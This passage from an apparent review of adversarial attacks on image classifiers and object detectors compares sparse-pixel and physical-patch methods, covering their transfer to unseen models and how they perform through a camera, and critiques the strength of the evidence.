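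3. **Update the generator.** The loss combines the attack loss, an L1 penalty on the mask, and a term that pulls the generator's position values towards the rounded ones.

Ming and colleagues use a fixed number of squares instead of the usual group penalty because ordinary gradient descent handles the group and L1 penalties badly together. They explain in their supplementary materials that the L1 term can push a pixel away from zero just after the group penalty has brought its whole block to zero.

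Training also needs two stages. The second adds the L1 penalty and pushes values more strongly towards rounded ones. When the full penalties applied from the start, the mask disappeared and training failed. Doodles have a similar problem, so their area term applies only after the attack first succeeds.

The table compares the better of two versions of this method with TSAA at nearly equal numbers of changed pixels. Success is the average over the three classifiers that the generator had not trained against:

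| Source model | Limit on each colour change | Pixels changed | TSAA | Ming and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 10 of 255 levels | about 14% | 41.6% | 47.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 of 255 levels | 10.5% | 33.3% | 39.1% |
| Inception-V3 | none | about 0.46% | 65.3% | 67.2% |
| ResNet-50 | none | 0.59% | 57.3% | 62.1% |

The gains were uneven across models. In the last row, success on Inception-V3 rose from 25.9% to 41.6%, while success on DenseNet-161 hardly changed and success on VGG-16 fell by three percentage points. The new generator also fooled its own source model more often in all four comparisons, so part of the gain may come from a stronger attack overall. The gain was much larger in a targeted test with the label "bubble", where average success on the other models rose from 7.7% to 37.7% with Inception-V3 as the source, and from 6.5% to 17.3% with ResNet-50.

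These results are better evidence about location than about compactness, since the selected squares cover 60% of the picture and the changed pixels can lie anywhere in them. A control with random pixels would also help, because the images TSAA made using Inception-V3 fooled VGG-16 86% of the time but Inception-V3 itself only 61% of the time. This suggests that a few hundred strongly coloured pixels easily disturb VGG-16.

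The models' labels offer some support for the idea that attacks transfer through shared features. When Inception-V3 was the source and the changes were faint, all four classifiers most often labelled the attacked images "spider web". The generators had apparently learned a texture that all four associate with webs. But attacks can also transfer in other ways. With ResNet-50 as the source, TSAA's images mostly became "jigsaw puzzle" on every classifier, while the new method's images received many different labels and still transferred better on average. Ming and colleagues suggest that their method instead damages the features of the original object.

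Neither method transferred well to vision transformers. When colour changes could be any size, the new method's average success rate was 18.4% for attacks made on Inception-V3 and 14.1% for those made on ResNet-50, compared with 16.4% and 11.4% for TSAA. Ming and colleagues suspect that transformers break up the structure of the changes when they divide the image into patches. But TSAA's success dropped just as sharply even though its changes have no group structure, so the cause is probably more general.

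### Comparing attacks at equal success

Comparing two attacks at the same number of changed pixels is reasonable, but using only one fixed budget can suggest a conflict that isn't there. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point about transfer and visibility in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, though they studied faint digital changes to the whole image, not the area of visible marks.

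With every colour value allowed to change by up to 16 of 255 levels, a basic attack succeeded 32% of the time and had an LPIPS visual difference of 0.155. A strong transfer attack succeeded 96% of the time but was more visible, with a difference of 0.293. Both success rates are averages over the source model and seven unseen models. When Dai and colleagues lowered the limit on colour changes for the strong attacks until they also succeeded only 32% of the time, those attacks were less visible than the basic one.

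The same reasoning applies to area. An attacker who cares about unseen models would use fewer pixels with Ming and colleagues' generator than with GreedyFool, even though the generator fools its own source model less reliably. GreedyFool fools ResNet-50 every time with 0.22% of the pixels, but it needs 0.75% to reach 34% success on other models. The generator reaches 62% on other models with 0.59%. A study of doodles could measure how much ink each method needs for, say, 25% success on an unseen classifier.

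### Marks in front of a camera

A camera blurs fine detail, shifts colours and changes the mark's position on the pixel grid. Gupta and colleagues tested this by photographing attacked images with a Pixel 7 phone from 20 centimetres away, with no tilt, and classifying the photographs with ResNet-50:

| Attack | Digital success | Success through the camera |
|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 99% | 46% |
| IMPACT | 85% | 52% |

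STROKE did better than IMPACT on digital images but worse through the camera. This fits the margin argument, because STROKE's untargeted search stops at the first wrong label. Its thin strokes may also blur more than IMPACT's larger connected pieces. However, the test is preliminary, and with 100 images per attack, a gap of six points would be within the margin of error. The test also lacks an error rate for photographs of the unaltered images, some of which the classifier may have mislabelled anyway.

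Wei and colleagues had far better results with their infrared patches. By default, the person wearing the patch stood indoors, 4 metres from the camera and facing it. Each test condition had a 20-second video, or about 200 frames, and a frame counted as a success if the detector's confidence stayed below 0.5:

| Condition | Success |
|---|---|
| Default | 94.7% |
| Turned by 10° | 92.0% |
| Turned by 20° | 89.1% |
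| Turned by 30° | 83.4% |
| 6 metres away | 77.3% |
| Sitting | 76.7% |
| Outdoors | 87.7% |

The default result is about as good as the 93.6% that Wei and colleagues achieved on digital images. The patch is uniformly grey, so the camera only has to capture its outline. Moving from 4 to 6 metres shrinks the patch's area in the image by more than half, but the patch still hid the person in over three-quarters of frames. As in Niederhut's shirt test, however, the frames come from one short video and are far from independent.

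Wei and colleagues also hid vehicles from a different kind of detector in 696 of 750 frames. They made the patch for the detector they tested, as they had in the person experiment, so neither experiment measured transfer to an unseen model.

Combining a camera with an unseen model is harder. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* built patches from clusters of pixels with a single colour, which lose less detail when the camera is further away. On digital images, one such patch lowered average precision to 22% on YOLOv2, the detector it was made for, and to 27% on the smallest YOLOv5 model, 49% on the transformer DETR and 69% on Faster R-CNN. Some of this drop comes from covering the person, since a patch of random noise lowered DETR to 78%. When filmed by a camera, the clustered patches generally worked better than an ordinary patch against YOLOv2. The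 researchers also tested them through the camera on unseen detectors, but described the results as "not good enough to be reported".
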